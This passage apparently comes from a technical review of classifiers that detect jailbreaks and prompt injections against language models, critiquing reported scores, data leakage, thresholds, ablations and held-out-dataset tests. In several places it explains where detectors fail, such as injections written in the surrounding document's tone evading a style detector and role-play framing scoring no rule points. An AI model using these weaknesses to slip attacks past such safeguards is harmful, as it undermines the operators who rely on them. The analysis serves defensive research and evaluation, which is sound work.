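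With the same type of classifier, training on fully matched data gave an F1 of 0.837, compared with 0.788 for unmatched data. Models trained on loosely organized data also relied on different features, such as the words "secret" and "password", which are signs of a sensitive topic but not of an attack. Corll also found that 18.6% of the evaluation prompts for the unmatched baseline had been in its training data, which would have greatly inflated its measured performance.

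The final version of Corll's classifier, trained on 5,000 prompts, had a recall of 96% and an F1 of 0.92 on 524 test cases. These two figures imply a false-positive rate of about 11%. Prompt Guard 2, a small neural detector from Meta, had a recall of 44% and an F1 of 0.59 on the same cases. Corll's classifier had an advantage because its training data was selected by the same rules as the test data.

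### When nearly every detector scores 100%

In *Adversarial Prompt Detection in Large Language Models*, Ergün and Onan (2025) compared eleven classifiers on 39,648 examples. GPT-3.5 wrote ordinary questions on ten topics, and the researchers turned about half of them into attacks by inserting a misleading word or sentence. Ten language models then answered the questions. The classical classifiers used TF-IDF weights of up to 5,000 terms as features.

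Given only the prompt, naive Bayes (a simple method that treats words as independent) recognized the attacks with 91% accuracy, and every other classifier reached nearly 100%. Scores this high suggest that the task was too easy. Ergün and Onan attribute them to the distinct vocabulary and syntax of the inserted text. Repeated prompts may also have raised the scores. If each question went to several of the ten models, the same prompt appears in several examples, and a random split can put copies of it in both the training and the test data. The attacks also aren't jailbreaks in the sense of T(P), because the underlying questions were harmless.

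The study also used a support vector machine to sort known attacks by type from the models' answers. Recall was low for changes to a single word and for misleading sentences placed before the question, and high for sentences inserted into the middle. The low recall for single-word attacks means that the classifier mistook many of them for sentence-level attacks, not for benign prompts, so it does not show that detectors miss subtle attacks more often. When the classifier had to decide from the answer whether there had been an attack at all, its accuracy was 68%, where guessing would give about 50%.

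Word counts can measure style as well as subject. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier to recognize successful jailbreaks from the model's output. Its highest-weighted phrases included "start by" and "here are", which are typical of instructions on any subject. The study concludes that the classifier works more like a detector of style than of safety.

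### Embeddings

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, trained separate classifiers on the vectors from four existing embedding models. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, instead fine-tuned the whole BERT network to detect jailbreaks. Training a separate classifier takes less compute, because the embedding model stays unchanged and an operator can quickly retrain the classifier.

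The data came mainly from Shen and colleagues' collection, with additions from two smaller sources. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, and held back 20% for testing. The paper lists 15,140 non-jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues, but that is the size of the whole collection, including its 1,405 jailbreaks, so some jailbreaks may also be labeled benign in the data.

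Galinkin and Sablotny tried four kinds of detector. The simplest finds the most similar known prompts by cosine similarity and assigns their label. The others were neural networks and two methods that combine decision trees, XGBoost and random forests. A random forest trains many trees, each on a random part of the data and features, and combines their predictions by vote. A forest with embeddings from the company Snowflake did best, with an F1 of 0.83. The best lookup detector reached 0.79. It missed fewer jailbreaks than the forest (12% against 22%) but flagged more benign prompts (3.1% against 0.9%), so part of the difference in F1 could come from where the threshold was set.

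The researchers then compared their forests with open detectors, including Meta's PromptGuard, on their own test set and two public ones.

| Test set | Detector | F1 | Benign prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out 20% | Snowflake forest | 0.83 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| | PromptGuard | 0.45 | 19.7% | 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | Snowflake forest | 0.28 | 0.2% | 81.3% |
| | PromptGuard | 0.53 | 2.0% | 18.7% |
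| JailbreakHub | Snowflake forest | 0.96 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| | PromptGuard | 0.30 | 50.7% | 4.5% |

Galinkin and Sablotny emphasize the result on JailbreakHub, which they call the most realistic of the three datasets. But JailbreakHub is Shen and colleagues' collection, which also supplied most of the training data, and this overlap may explain the result. If the forest recognized every jailbreak in the 80% of the data it had trained on and missed 21.9% of those in the remaining 20%, it would miss roughly 0.2 × 21.9%, or 4.4%, of the whole collection, which is almost exactly the reported figure. The held-out result of 0.83 is therefore a better estimate of how well the forest handles new prompts from the same sources.

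The forest missed four out of five jailbreaks in ToxicChat, which was not part of the training data. A second forest, using an NVIDIA embedding model, missed only 30% but flagged 4.6% of the benign prompts. Jailbreaks make up only about 2% of ToxicChat, so the second forest's F1 was still 0.33.

NVIDIA, where both researchers work, turned the Snowflake forest into a product, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*. Its model card reports the same F1 of 0.96 on JailbreakHub. The training data listed there differs partly from the paper's and omits Shen and colleagues' collection, but all three scores match the paper's to four decimal places. Two models trained on different data are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the card gives little reason to think that the overlap between training and test data was removed.

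*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) also fine-tunes the embedding model to move harmful and benign examples apart, then classifies a prompt by its distance from a few representative points. This was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than a trained classifier on the same embeddings on two benchmarks, and 1.76 points less accurate on a third. The choice of classifier seems to matter little once the embeddings separate the classes well.

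### Ratings of manner and content

Detectors that use only style appear to be rare. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes one that looks for a change of author within a document, using function words, variation in sentence length and vocabulary richness. It is designed to detect indirect prompt injection, which inserts text by a second author into a document. A jailbreak prompt written by one person contains no such change, although a copied template with the user's own question at the end might.

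In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use four features that they call linguistic. Their data are 2,302 messages from 158 conversations on a platform where medical students practice with a simulated patient. Two people labeled each message as a jailbreak or not, and six rated it on four scales.

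| Feature | Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 3 steps, from unprofessional to appropriate | Mostly manner |
| Medical relevance | 3 steps, from irrelevant to relevant | Subject |
| Ethical behavior | 5 steps, from dangerous to safe | Mostly what the student says or proposes |
| Contextual distraction | 4 steps, from highly distracting to not distracting | Whether the message fits the conversation |

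The researchers averaged the six ratings and fine-tuned BERT-type models to predict each average from the text. A second classifier then uses the four predicted ratings to label the message as a jailbreak or not. An instructor can therefore see, for example, that a message scored low on relevance, which a raw embedding would not show.

A random forest had an F1 of 0.78 on 281 messages from 11 conversations kept out of training. Based on its precision and recall, it caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks and raised 17 false alarms. Logistic regression did about as well, with 52 caught and 22 false alarms. Classifiers given human ratings instead of predicted ones reached an F1 of up to 0.87, so errors in predicting the ratings lowered F1 by up to 0.09.

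Professionalism is the only feature that is mainly about how a student writes. The system's errors show how the features can conflict. It missed a question about the patient's family history that ended by asking about clowns, which is irrelevant but mild in tone. It also missed students who politely asked for the answer to the case, and an instruction to listen to the patient's forehead, which sounds medical but makes no sense. It wrongly flagged friendly slang that the annotators had accepted, and short replies such as "Good for you", which are harmless but have no medical content. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the features separately, so these results can't show whether the system relies on style or content.

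It's not surprising that the four features predict the label, because they measure the same qualities that define it. The study counts a message as a jailbreak if its professionalism, relevance, ethics or fit with the context deteriorates as the student tries to steer the model off task. This definition covers much more than attempts to get around safety training. A student who jokes with the simulated patient may count as a jailbreaker, so the result may not carry over to a general chatbot.

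### Why the scores can't be ranked

The scores reported for these detectors are not directly comparable. *GuardNet* (2026) cites an F1 of 0.92 for Corll's detector, an F1 of 0.96 for Galinkin and Sablotny's, and an AUC of 0.9947 for a third, MoJE. Each figure comes from a different test, and AUC is a different measure from F1.

A detector's score can vary widely with the dataset used to test it. PromptGuard's F1 was 0.45, 0.53 and 0.30 on Galinkin and Sablotny's three datasets, and differences in the benign prompts probably explain much of this variation. In JailbreakHub, where many benign prompts ask a chatbot to play a character, PromptGuard flagged half of all benign prompts. In ToxicChat, where the benign prompts are ordinary messages to a chatbot, it flagged 2% of them. The ranking of detectors can also change between datasets. The Snowflake forest beat PromptGuard on two of the three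 and lost to it on the other.

The attacks used in testing differ just as much. A perplexity filter that catches every GCG suffix was tested on a different problem from a word-count detector that catches 96.5% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and injections. Alon and Kamfonas's detector would have scored anywhere from 0% to 99% recall, depending on the proportion of human-written prompts in the test set.

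The detectors also set their thresholds differently. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity among plain harmful requests, Alon and Kamfonas chose theirs to maximize F2, and NVIDIA set the default for its length rule at the average value for jailbreaks. If only recall is reported, a detector with a strict threshold can look worse than a similar one with a loose threshold.

Finally, F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test set. With attacks as the positive class, Rao and colleagues' detector has an F1 of 0.95, and the Snowflake forest has an F1 of 0.83 on its held-out data. But attacks made up about 67% of the first test set and 9% of the second. With the same error rates and 9% attacks, the F1 of Rao and colleagues' detector would fall to about 0.60. That is lower than the Snowflake forest's F1, but it doesn't prove that embeddings are better than word counts, because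 the two detectors were tested on different attacks and different benign prompts.

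## Experiments that add or remove kinds of feature

In an ablation, researchers add or remove one component of a detector, keep everything else fixed and measure the change in performance. Comparing the published scores of separate detectors can't show which features matter, because the data and thresholds differ along with the features. The ablations published so far cover word counts, hand-written cues, embeddings and one style detector. Most of their data are prompt injections, or injections mixed with harmful requests.

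### From word counts to fine-tuned encoders

Akinrele and Gowda trained a series of detectors on the same 694 prompts, 504 attacks and 190 benign. The prompts came from AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests), JailbreakBench (harmful and benign requests on similar themes), and a prompt-injection dataset by the company Deepset. The researchers set the thresholds on another 149 prompts, tested on 149 more, and repeated the experiment with three random splits. All three splits come from the same 992 prompts, so the variation between them probably understates the uncertainty.

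Three outside test sets played no part in training or in the choice of thresholds:

- **HarmBench and Alpaca:** 384 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from the dataset Alpaca.
- **Hard negatives:** 339 prompt injections and 339 benign prompts full of suspicious words, from a dataset called NotInject.
- **Standard injections:** 1,993 injections and 1,993 benign prompts from a benchmark by the company Qualifire.

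The simplest detector applies logistic regression to TF-IDF weights for words and pairs of words. The next adds cue flags, which are yes-or-no features for override language, mentions of the system prompt, calls to disregard rules and the assignment of a new role. Another adds the structural rules, which give a prompt points for explicit attack patterns. Separately, the researchers trained logistic regression on embeddings from BGE, an existing model they left unchanged. They also fine-tuned two neural encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and combined RoBERTa's output with the structural rules. The table gives each detector's macro-F1, averaged over the three splits.

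| Detector | Same sources as training | HarmBench and Alpaca | Hard negatives | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Word counts + cue flags | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Word counts + cue flags + rules | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Embeddings | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa + rules | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
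| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The best detector depends on the test set. Embeddings clearly beat word counts on HarmBench and Alpaca, but word counts clearly beat everything else on the hard negatives.

Some of the differences come from the thresholds, not the features. On prompts from its own sources, the word-count detector was only 60% accurate, while flagging every prompt would have been 73% accurate. Yet its ROC-AUC was 0.90, close to the 0.93 of the embeddings. It ranked the prompts well, but its threshold, based on 149 validation prompts of which only 41 were benign, did not suit the test prompts. On two of the outside sets, the detectors did differ in how well they ranked prompts. Word counts had a lower ROC-AUC than embeddings on HarmBench and Alpaca (0.67 versus 0.83) but a higher one on the hard negatives (0.92 versus 0.65).

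Poor calibration can't explain why several detectors catch so few attacks at low false-positive rates, though Akinrele and Gowda suspect it does and suggest rescaling the scores. They read these detection rates off the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling keeps that order, so it wouldn't change them. A detector that catches few attacks at a 1% false-positive rate has given some benign prompts higher scores than most of the attacks.

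Combining the kinds of feature did not preserve the strengths of each. One hybrid starts from the embedding score and, where that score is uncertain, uses a small learned model to add other signals. It scored 0.74 on HarmBench and Alpaca, slightly above embeddings alone, but 0.66 on the hard negatives, far below word counts alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught none of the attacks among the hard negatives.

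### NotInject and the trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, created NotInject to measure how often detectors flag harmless prompts because of single words. They ranked the words in a set of injections and in a set of ordinary prompts by frequency and took the difference between the two ranks:

Δr(w) = R_benign(w) − R_attack(w)

A word that ranks 2,000th in ordinary prompts and 50th in injections gets a difference of 1,950, which makes it a candidate trigger word. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that have little to do with attacks, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used these words to write 339 harmless sentences, of which 113 had one trigger word, 113 had two and 113 had three. The researchers checked every sentence by hand.

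Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of these sentences, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary benign prompts in the same study, so trigger words can explain only part of its failure. ProtectAI's detector gives clearer evidence, because it flagged 14% of ordinary benign prompts and 43% of those in NotInject. Li and Liu compare such results with random guessing at 50%. This is a poor baseline for a test without attacks, because a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing in NotInject but missed 72% of the attacks in the study's other test sets.

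Newer guard models rarely flag the harmless sentences in NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, the worst of the models it tested, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, and a new model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none at all. These low rates don't show that the models can distinguish an injection from a harmless sentence with the same words, because a guard model can also let most attacks through, as ShieldGemma did in Rao and colleagues' test.

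Li and Liu also tried to make their own detector less sensitive to trigger words. They ran each token in its vocabulary through the detector separately and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 benign sentences from random combinations of those tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences added. The share of NotInject prompts it classified as benign rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%. A suspicious word therefore need not mislead a detector trained on enough harmless uses of it. The gain is probably smaller on other benign prompts, though, because the same model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences from similar instructions.

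### Why cue flags and embeddings fail on hard negatives

Cue flags detect much the same language that NotInject puts into harmless sentences, which may explain the drop from 0.81 to 0.62 when Akinrele and Gowda added the flags to word counts. The drop is largest when few false alarms are allowed.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
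| Word counts | 0.92 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| Word counts + cue flags | 0.78 | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Embeddings | 0.65 | 1% | 10% | 17% |

Adding the cue flags made the detector no better than chance at a 1% false-positive rate, where random scoring would catch 1% of attacks.

Four yes-or-no features can outweigh thousands of word weights partly because their values are larger. TF-IDF software usually scales each prompt's vector to length 1, so a single word often has a value of around 0.2. With a weight of 2, that word adds 0.4 to the sum z in logistic regression, while a flag with the same weight adds 2. Word pairs retain some context that a broad flag loses. A word-pair detector treats "ignore this" and "ignore previous" as different features, but both might set off a flag for override language.

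Trigger words can't be the whole explanation. The flags also lowered the ROC-AUC on the standard injections, from 0.74 to 0.67, although the benign prompts in that set weren't chosen to resemble attacks. And they raised it from 0.67 to 0.74 on HarmBench and Alpaca, which probably contain few injection cues. This suggests that the flags received unsuitable weights in training. If many of the training attacks were plain harmful requests without any cues, and some benign prompts assigned the model a role, a flag could even have counted as evidence that a prompt was benign. Akinrele and Gowda don't report the weights, which would show whether this happened.

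The embeddings probably fail for a related reason. A classifier trained largely on harmful requests learns which regions of the embedding space contain harmful subjects. An injection that redirects a translation task has no harmful subject, while a harmless question about computer security has a subject that sounds close to harmful. The embeddings did much better on the standard injections, with a ROC-AUC of 0.80, so they must contain some information about injections, but it disappears when the benign prompts use the same vocabulary as the injections.

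Akinrele and Gowda attribute the success of word counts to wording specific to this dataset, not to a general ability to recognize injections. One model wrote all the benign sentences, and the attacks come from an unrelated source, so a detector can benefit from any difference between the two, even one that has nothing to do with attacks. The researchers kept function words and punctuation during preprocessing, which would let the word counts pick up differences in style.

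LLM Guard, an open toolkit that uses the commercial-grade ProtectAI detector, also did worse on the hard negatives, with a macro-F1 of 0.45 compared with 0.72 on the standard injections. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 339 attacks in the hard-negative set. The small training set is therefore not the only reason detectors fail on these prompts.

### What structural rules add

The structural rules are more elaborate than the cue flags. They add points when suspicious patterns occur together, such as an attempt to override instructions and a request to encode the answer. They subtract points when a prompt with no sign of an attack merely discusses jailbreaks or has an educational context. A request to proceed step by step counts only when there is also stronger evidence.

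Adding the rules to word counts and cue flags raised macro-F1 on all four test sets by 0.02 to 0.05, which is no more than the variation between splits. On both injection sets, the combined detector still scored lower than word counts alone. The experiment didn't test the rules alone or with only word counts, so it can't show how much the rules would help without the flags lowering the scores.

The test with RoBERTa is easier to interpret. The researchers froze the trained encoder and fitted a small logistic regression to its output and the rule scores, so any change in the results comes from the regression. Each cell in the table shows the result for RoBERTa alone and then with the rules.

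| Test set | Macro-F1 | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 55% → 56% | 98% → 98% |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 44% → 46% | 63% → 63% |
| Hard negatives | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.83 → 0.76 | 11% → 28% | 57% → 53% |
| Standard injections | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 10% → 12% | 47% → 48% |

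On the hard negatives, the rules more than doubled the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate but made the overall ranking worse. This could happen if a minority of attacks triggered the heaviest rules and rose to the top of the ranking, while many others fell below benign prompts that triggered lighter rules. The gain was 17 percentage points when the detector used separate rule scores, but with a single total score the detection rate fell from 11% to 10%. RoBERTa's own rate also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

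On HarmBench and Alpaca, the improvement at 1% amounts to detecting about eight more of 384 attacks, which is within the variation between splits. Akinrele and Gowda describe the rules' contribution as selective and value them mainly because an operator can see which rule fired. The results support this modest view, but the losses in ROC-AUC on both injection sets deserve as much attention as the gains at 1%.

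The rules also depend on explicit wording. In one of the researchers' own examples, a prompt openly gives the model an unrestricted persona and scores 4.8 points. Another asks for the steps of a phishing attack, framed as a research scenario and a role-play, and scores 0.9 for its harmful subject. The framing earns no points, although it is a common jailbreak strategy.

### Subject or strategy

Meaning appears to matter more than wording for detecting jailbreaks in the results on HarmBench and Alpaca, but this may be because AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of plain harmful requests. In the formula T(P), they contain many examples of P and few of T. A detector can therefore separate HarmBench from Alpaca by recognizing the topics of crime and weapons, without detecting role-play or fake authority. Embeddings are well suited to this because words about related crimes have similar vectors.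 A detector based on word counts gives no weight to a harmful word that did not occur in the 694 training prompts.

The results on the other test sets fit this explanation. Embeddings led word counts by 0.15 in ROC-AUC on HarmBench and Alpaca, where most attacks can be recognized by their subject. They led by 0.06 on the standard injections and trailed by 0.28 on the hard negatives. The sets differ in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. The benign requests in JailbreakBench share themes with the harmful ones, which should have made it harder for the detectors to rely on subject alone, but these requests were only part of the training data.

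An experiment could separate the effects of subject and strategy by varying each independently. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) provides suitable data in GoalFrameBench, a collection of prompt pairs in which only the goal or only the framing changes. The goal roughly corresponds to subject, and the framing to strategy. The paper's detector, FrameShield, detects unusual framing from a language model's internal activations, which simple input-only detectors don't use, but one could train word-count and embedding classifiers on the same pairs. If embeddings lost their lead over word counts once attacks and benign prompts shared the same subjects, that lead would have come from the subject.

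None of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets pairs a prompt with its paraphrase, so their experiment can't measure robustness to paraphrase, although they present their embedding detector as a direct test of it. The detector has no topic model and none of the usual style measures, such as sentence length or the share of function words. Its closest equivalent to a style measure is a rule that subtracts 0.4 points from the scores of prompts longer than 220 tokens and 0.6 from those longer than 320. Jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, so this rule would lower the score of a typical one.

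### Heuristic flags beside DeBERTa

Ji, Li and Mao (2025), in *Detection Method for Prompt Injection*, tested a similar combination and found clearer gains. Their detector turns a prompt into a vector with DeBERTa, adds ten yes-or-no features and passes everything to a small neural network. Eight of the features check for groups of words and their synonyms, such as words about urgency, secrecy or fiction. The other two detect repeated words and series of questions and answers. Some of the word lists are so broad that many harmless prompts must trigger at least one feature. For example, "great" and "nice" count as signs of flattery, and "time" counts as a sign of urgency.

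The researchers trained on 10,400 prompts, then tested on 1,300 from the same dataset and on two outside sets of 610 and 354 prompts. They started with DeBERTa alone, then added the word flags, then the two pattern flags.

| Test set | F1, DeBERTa alone | F1 with word flags | F1 with all flags | Precision, DeBERTa alone → all flags | Recall, DeBERTa alone → all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% → 98.0% | 93.3% → 98.6% |
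| Ivanleomk | 94.6% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 97.7% → 98.2% | 91.8% → 93.9% |
| Deepset | 84.2% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 91.6% → 97.0% | 77.9% → 84.3% |

The largest improvement is on the Deepset data, which contain about 154 attacks. DeBERTa alone caught 120 of them and raised 11 false alarms. With all the flags, the detector caught about 130 and raised 4 false alarms. On the researchers' own dataset, adding the flags raised recall but lowered precision. Ji and colleagues explain that the pattern flags cover more attack variants but inevitably also catch some harmless prompts.

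The full detector's reported scores on the researchers' own dataset are inconsistent. Its precision and recall imply about 17 errors in 1,300 prompts, but its accuracy of 97.94% implies about 27. The detector with only the word flags made about 28 errors, so adding the pattern flags removed either about 11 errors or about one, depending on which figure is right. The Deepset results have a similar mismatch of two or three prompts.

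Ji and colleagues report one run of each version, so it is hard to tell how much of a one- or two-point gain is due to chance. They also added the flags in only one order and never trained a detector on the flags alone. The result still shows that the flags can help an encoder, at least on Deepset, where the gain was largest, at 6 points.

The training data may explain why cue flags spoiled the word-count detector but not this network. Ji and colleagues knew that an attack pattern doesn't always mean an attack, so they had GPT-4o write both malicious and benign examples for each of 15 patterns. The network could then learn that a flag is weak evidence unless the rest of the prompt supports it. Testing the detector on NotInject would have shown whether this worked, but they did not do so.

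### A style detector in a larger system

Stylistic features have had only one comparable test, and it concerns indirect injections. *Beyond Pattern Matching* added its detector for changes of author to a set of 26 pattern-matching rules. The detector divides a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features in each. They include function words, average word and sentence length, punctuation and the variety of the vocabulary, along with commands and capital letters. It scales the nine values so that they add up to 1 and compares neighboring windows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two windows P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

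JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

Two identical windows have a divergence of 0. With two features, the windows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) have a divergence of about 0.10. The detector flags the document if the largest divergence between neighboring windows exceeds a threshold, which was 0.06 in one test.

The main test used 80 synthetic documents, 30 of which contained an injection. The pattern rules alone caught 24, with an F1 of 0.889. Adding the style detector let the system catch all 30 without a false alarm, for an F1 of 1.000. The result was the same when the style detector was replaced with a sequence-alignment detector, which compares word order with that of known attacks and allows synonyms, and when both detectors were used.

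The style detector changed none of the results on five public datasets. It stays inactive on inputs of fewer than 100 tokens, where its measurements are unreliable, and most of the public examples are shorter than that. The alignment detector raised the number of attacks caught on the Deepset data from 1 to 14 out of 60, but it also raised the number of false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 out of 339. Its synonym lists also match harmless phrases, the same weakness that trigger words expose in word-based detectors.

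The perfect score on the synthetic documents is weak evidence that style features work in general. The injected passages were blatant commands, often in capitals, inside calm business prose, and three of the nine features measure commands or capitals. A later test used 50 other documents, 30 of which contained injections written in the same tone as the surrounding text. On its own, the style detector caught none of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The full system caught 22, also with 2 false alarms. The style detector therefore contributed no catches and may have caused both false alarms.

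The documents in both tests come from templates, and 30 injections are too few for precise estimates. Still, the drop from perfect detection to none is too large to be due to chance. The detector detects abrupt changes in tone, so it misses injections written in the document's own tone.

### Why a removed family can look unimportant

In the synthetic test, adding the style detector to the pattern rules catches six more attacks. Removing it from the full system loses none of those six, because the alignment detector also catches them. The two detectors are redundant on these documents, and an ablation that removes only one component at a time can't show the value of redundant components.

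The same thing happens with correlated features in a single classifier. Suppose that word features and style features catch largely the same attacks.

| Features in the detector | Attacks caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Words and style | 82 |
| Words only | 80 |
| Style only | 78 |
| Neither | 0 |

Without the style features, the detector catches 2 fewer attacks, and without the word features it catches 4 fewer. These small losses can understate the importance of the two families, which together account for all 82 detected attacks. The order in which features are added also matters, because the word features seem to contribute 80 detections if they are added first and 4 if they are added last.

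Statisticians call the method of dropping a variable and refitting the model LOCO, for "leave out covariates". In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) use the term "correlation bias" for the distortion that correlated variables cause in this measure, and they propose a correction. In the extreme case, two perfectly correlated variables both get an importance of zero, however well they predict the outcome (*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, 2025).

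One can also scramble a feature's values across prompts without retraining the detector. Suppose two flags, x₁ and x₂, always agree, and the detector uses z = −1 + x₁ + x₂. A prompt with both flags has z = 1 and a score of 0.73. If one drops x₂ and retrains, the detector can learn z = −1 + 2x₁ and give every prompt the same score as before, so x₂ looks useless. If one scrambles x₂ instead, some prompts with x₁ = 1 now have x₂ = 0, and their score falls to 0.50. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives the general result that correlation affects importance measured by retraining but not importance measured by scrambling.

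Retraining without a feature measures how much information the other features lack, while scrambling the feature measures how much the finished detector depends on it. Dependence matters for rewording because the detector is not retrained after a prompt is reworded. For example, a detector may rely heavily on the word "ignore" even though the rest of the prompt contains enough evidence to replace it.

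Another remedy is to average each family's contribution over every order in which the families can be added. These averages are called Shapley values. In the example, words contribute (80 + 4)/2 = 42 attacks and style contributes (78 + 2)/2 = 40, for a total of 82. The averages don't show that either family alone could catch most of these attacks, so it helps to report each family's result alone as well.

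In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses five groups of features, 42 in total, from simulated conversations with AI agents. They tested each group alone, then tested the detector without that group. The 11 prompt features, such as length and suspicious keywords, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.81 alone. Removing them from the full detector lowered its ROC-AUC only from 0.96 to 0.92, because the other groups contain much of the same information.

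The measured effect of removing features depends on the choice of measure here too. In Yu and colleagues' ablation table, F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.65 without the session features, which summarize earlier activity, and to 0.68 without the features of the conversation's trajectory, such as rising risk from turn to turn. Yet they write that removing the trajectory features does the most damage. Removing the session features leaves the ROC-AUC at 0.96, so the loss in F1 probably comes from the threshold. The full detector's F1 also differs between the ablation (0.81) and the main comparison (0.76), a gap nearly as large as the effect of removing the prompt features.

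A full comparison of word counts, topic proportions, embeddings and style measures for detecting jailbreak prompts would need only 15 detectors, one for each combination of these four kinds of feature. Computing power is not an obstacle, because all of Akinrele and Gowda's experiments, including those with fine-tuned encoders, ran on a laptop in about 40 minutes.

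## Tests on datasets and attack types left out of training

Researchers usually pool several datasets, shuffle the prompts and set some aside for testing, so the test prompts come from the same sources as the training data. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only benign prompts, a detector can do well on this test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Stricter tests keep a whole dataset, or every jailbreak of one type, out of training. Detectors usually do worse on these tests, but how much worse depends on what the researchers leave out.

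### How a dataset gives away the label

The datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) include Mosscap, which supplied about 10,000 prompts, all of them attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Each prompt comes with the same instructions to the chatbot, which include the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A word-count detector trained on 80% of Mosscap along with ordinary prompts could catch every Mosscap attack in the other 20%, without a false alarm, just by giving "lighthouse" a large weight. A detector that relied on this word would miss the same attack on a chatbot with a different password.

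Real word-count detectors have picked up similar clues. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in PDF files, a TF-IDF detector scored perfectly on held-out files, but its highest-weighted terms included tokens left over from how the researchers generated the files. The TF-IDF classifier in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* gave a high weight to "url_0", apparently a placeholder from preprocessing.

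Holding out whole datasets removes this advantage. The procedure has three steps:

1. Set aside one dataset and train the detector on all the others.
2. Test the detector on the dataset that was set aside.
3. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once.

Machine-learning researchers had already used this method to test whether image and text classifiers work outside their training data. Fomin applied it to malicious prompts on a much larger scale than studies such as Akinrele and Gowda's, which used three outside test sets.

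### The fall from 0.996 to 0.912

Fomin compiled 18 datasets with 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, direct and indirect prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and benign text such as office e-mails. Fomin merged one small dataset into Mosscap because the two shared instructions, which left 17 for the hold-out test. Six of these contain only attacks, and five contain only benign prompts.

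Fomin trained a logistic regression to detect attacks from activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The activations came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message. In five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, the ROC-AUC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training, which means the chance that a benign prompt scores higher than an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the ROC-AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

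Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare the detector's accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with its accuracy on a dataset left out of training.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
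| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office e-mails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks that manipulate context, and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so differences of a point or two mean little. The drops for Jayavibhav and Qualifire matter most because both datasets contain attacks and benign prompts. A detector can't classify those prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from, so it must have learned something else that applies only within each dataset.

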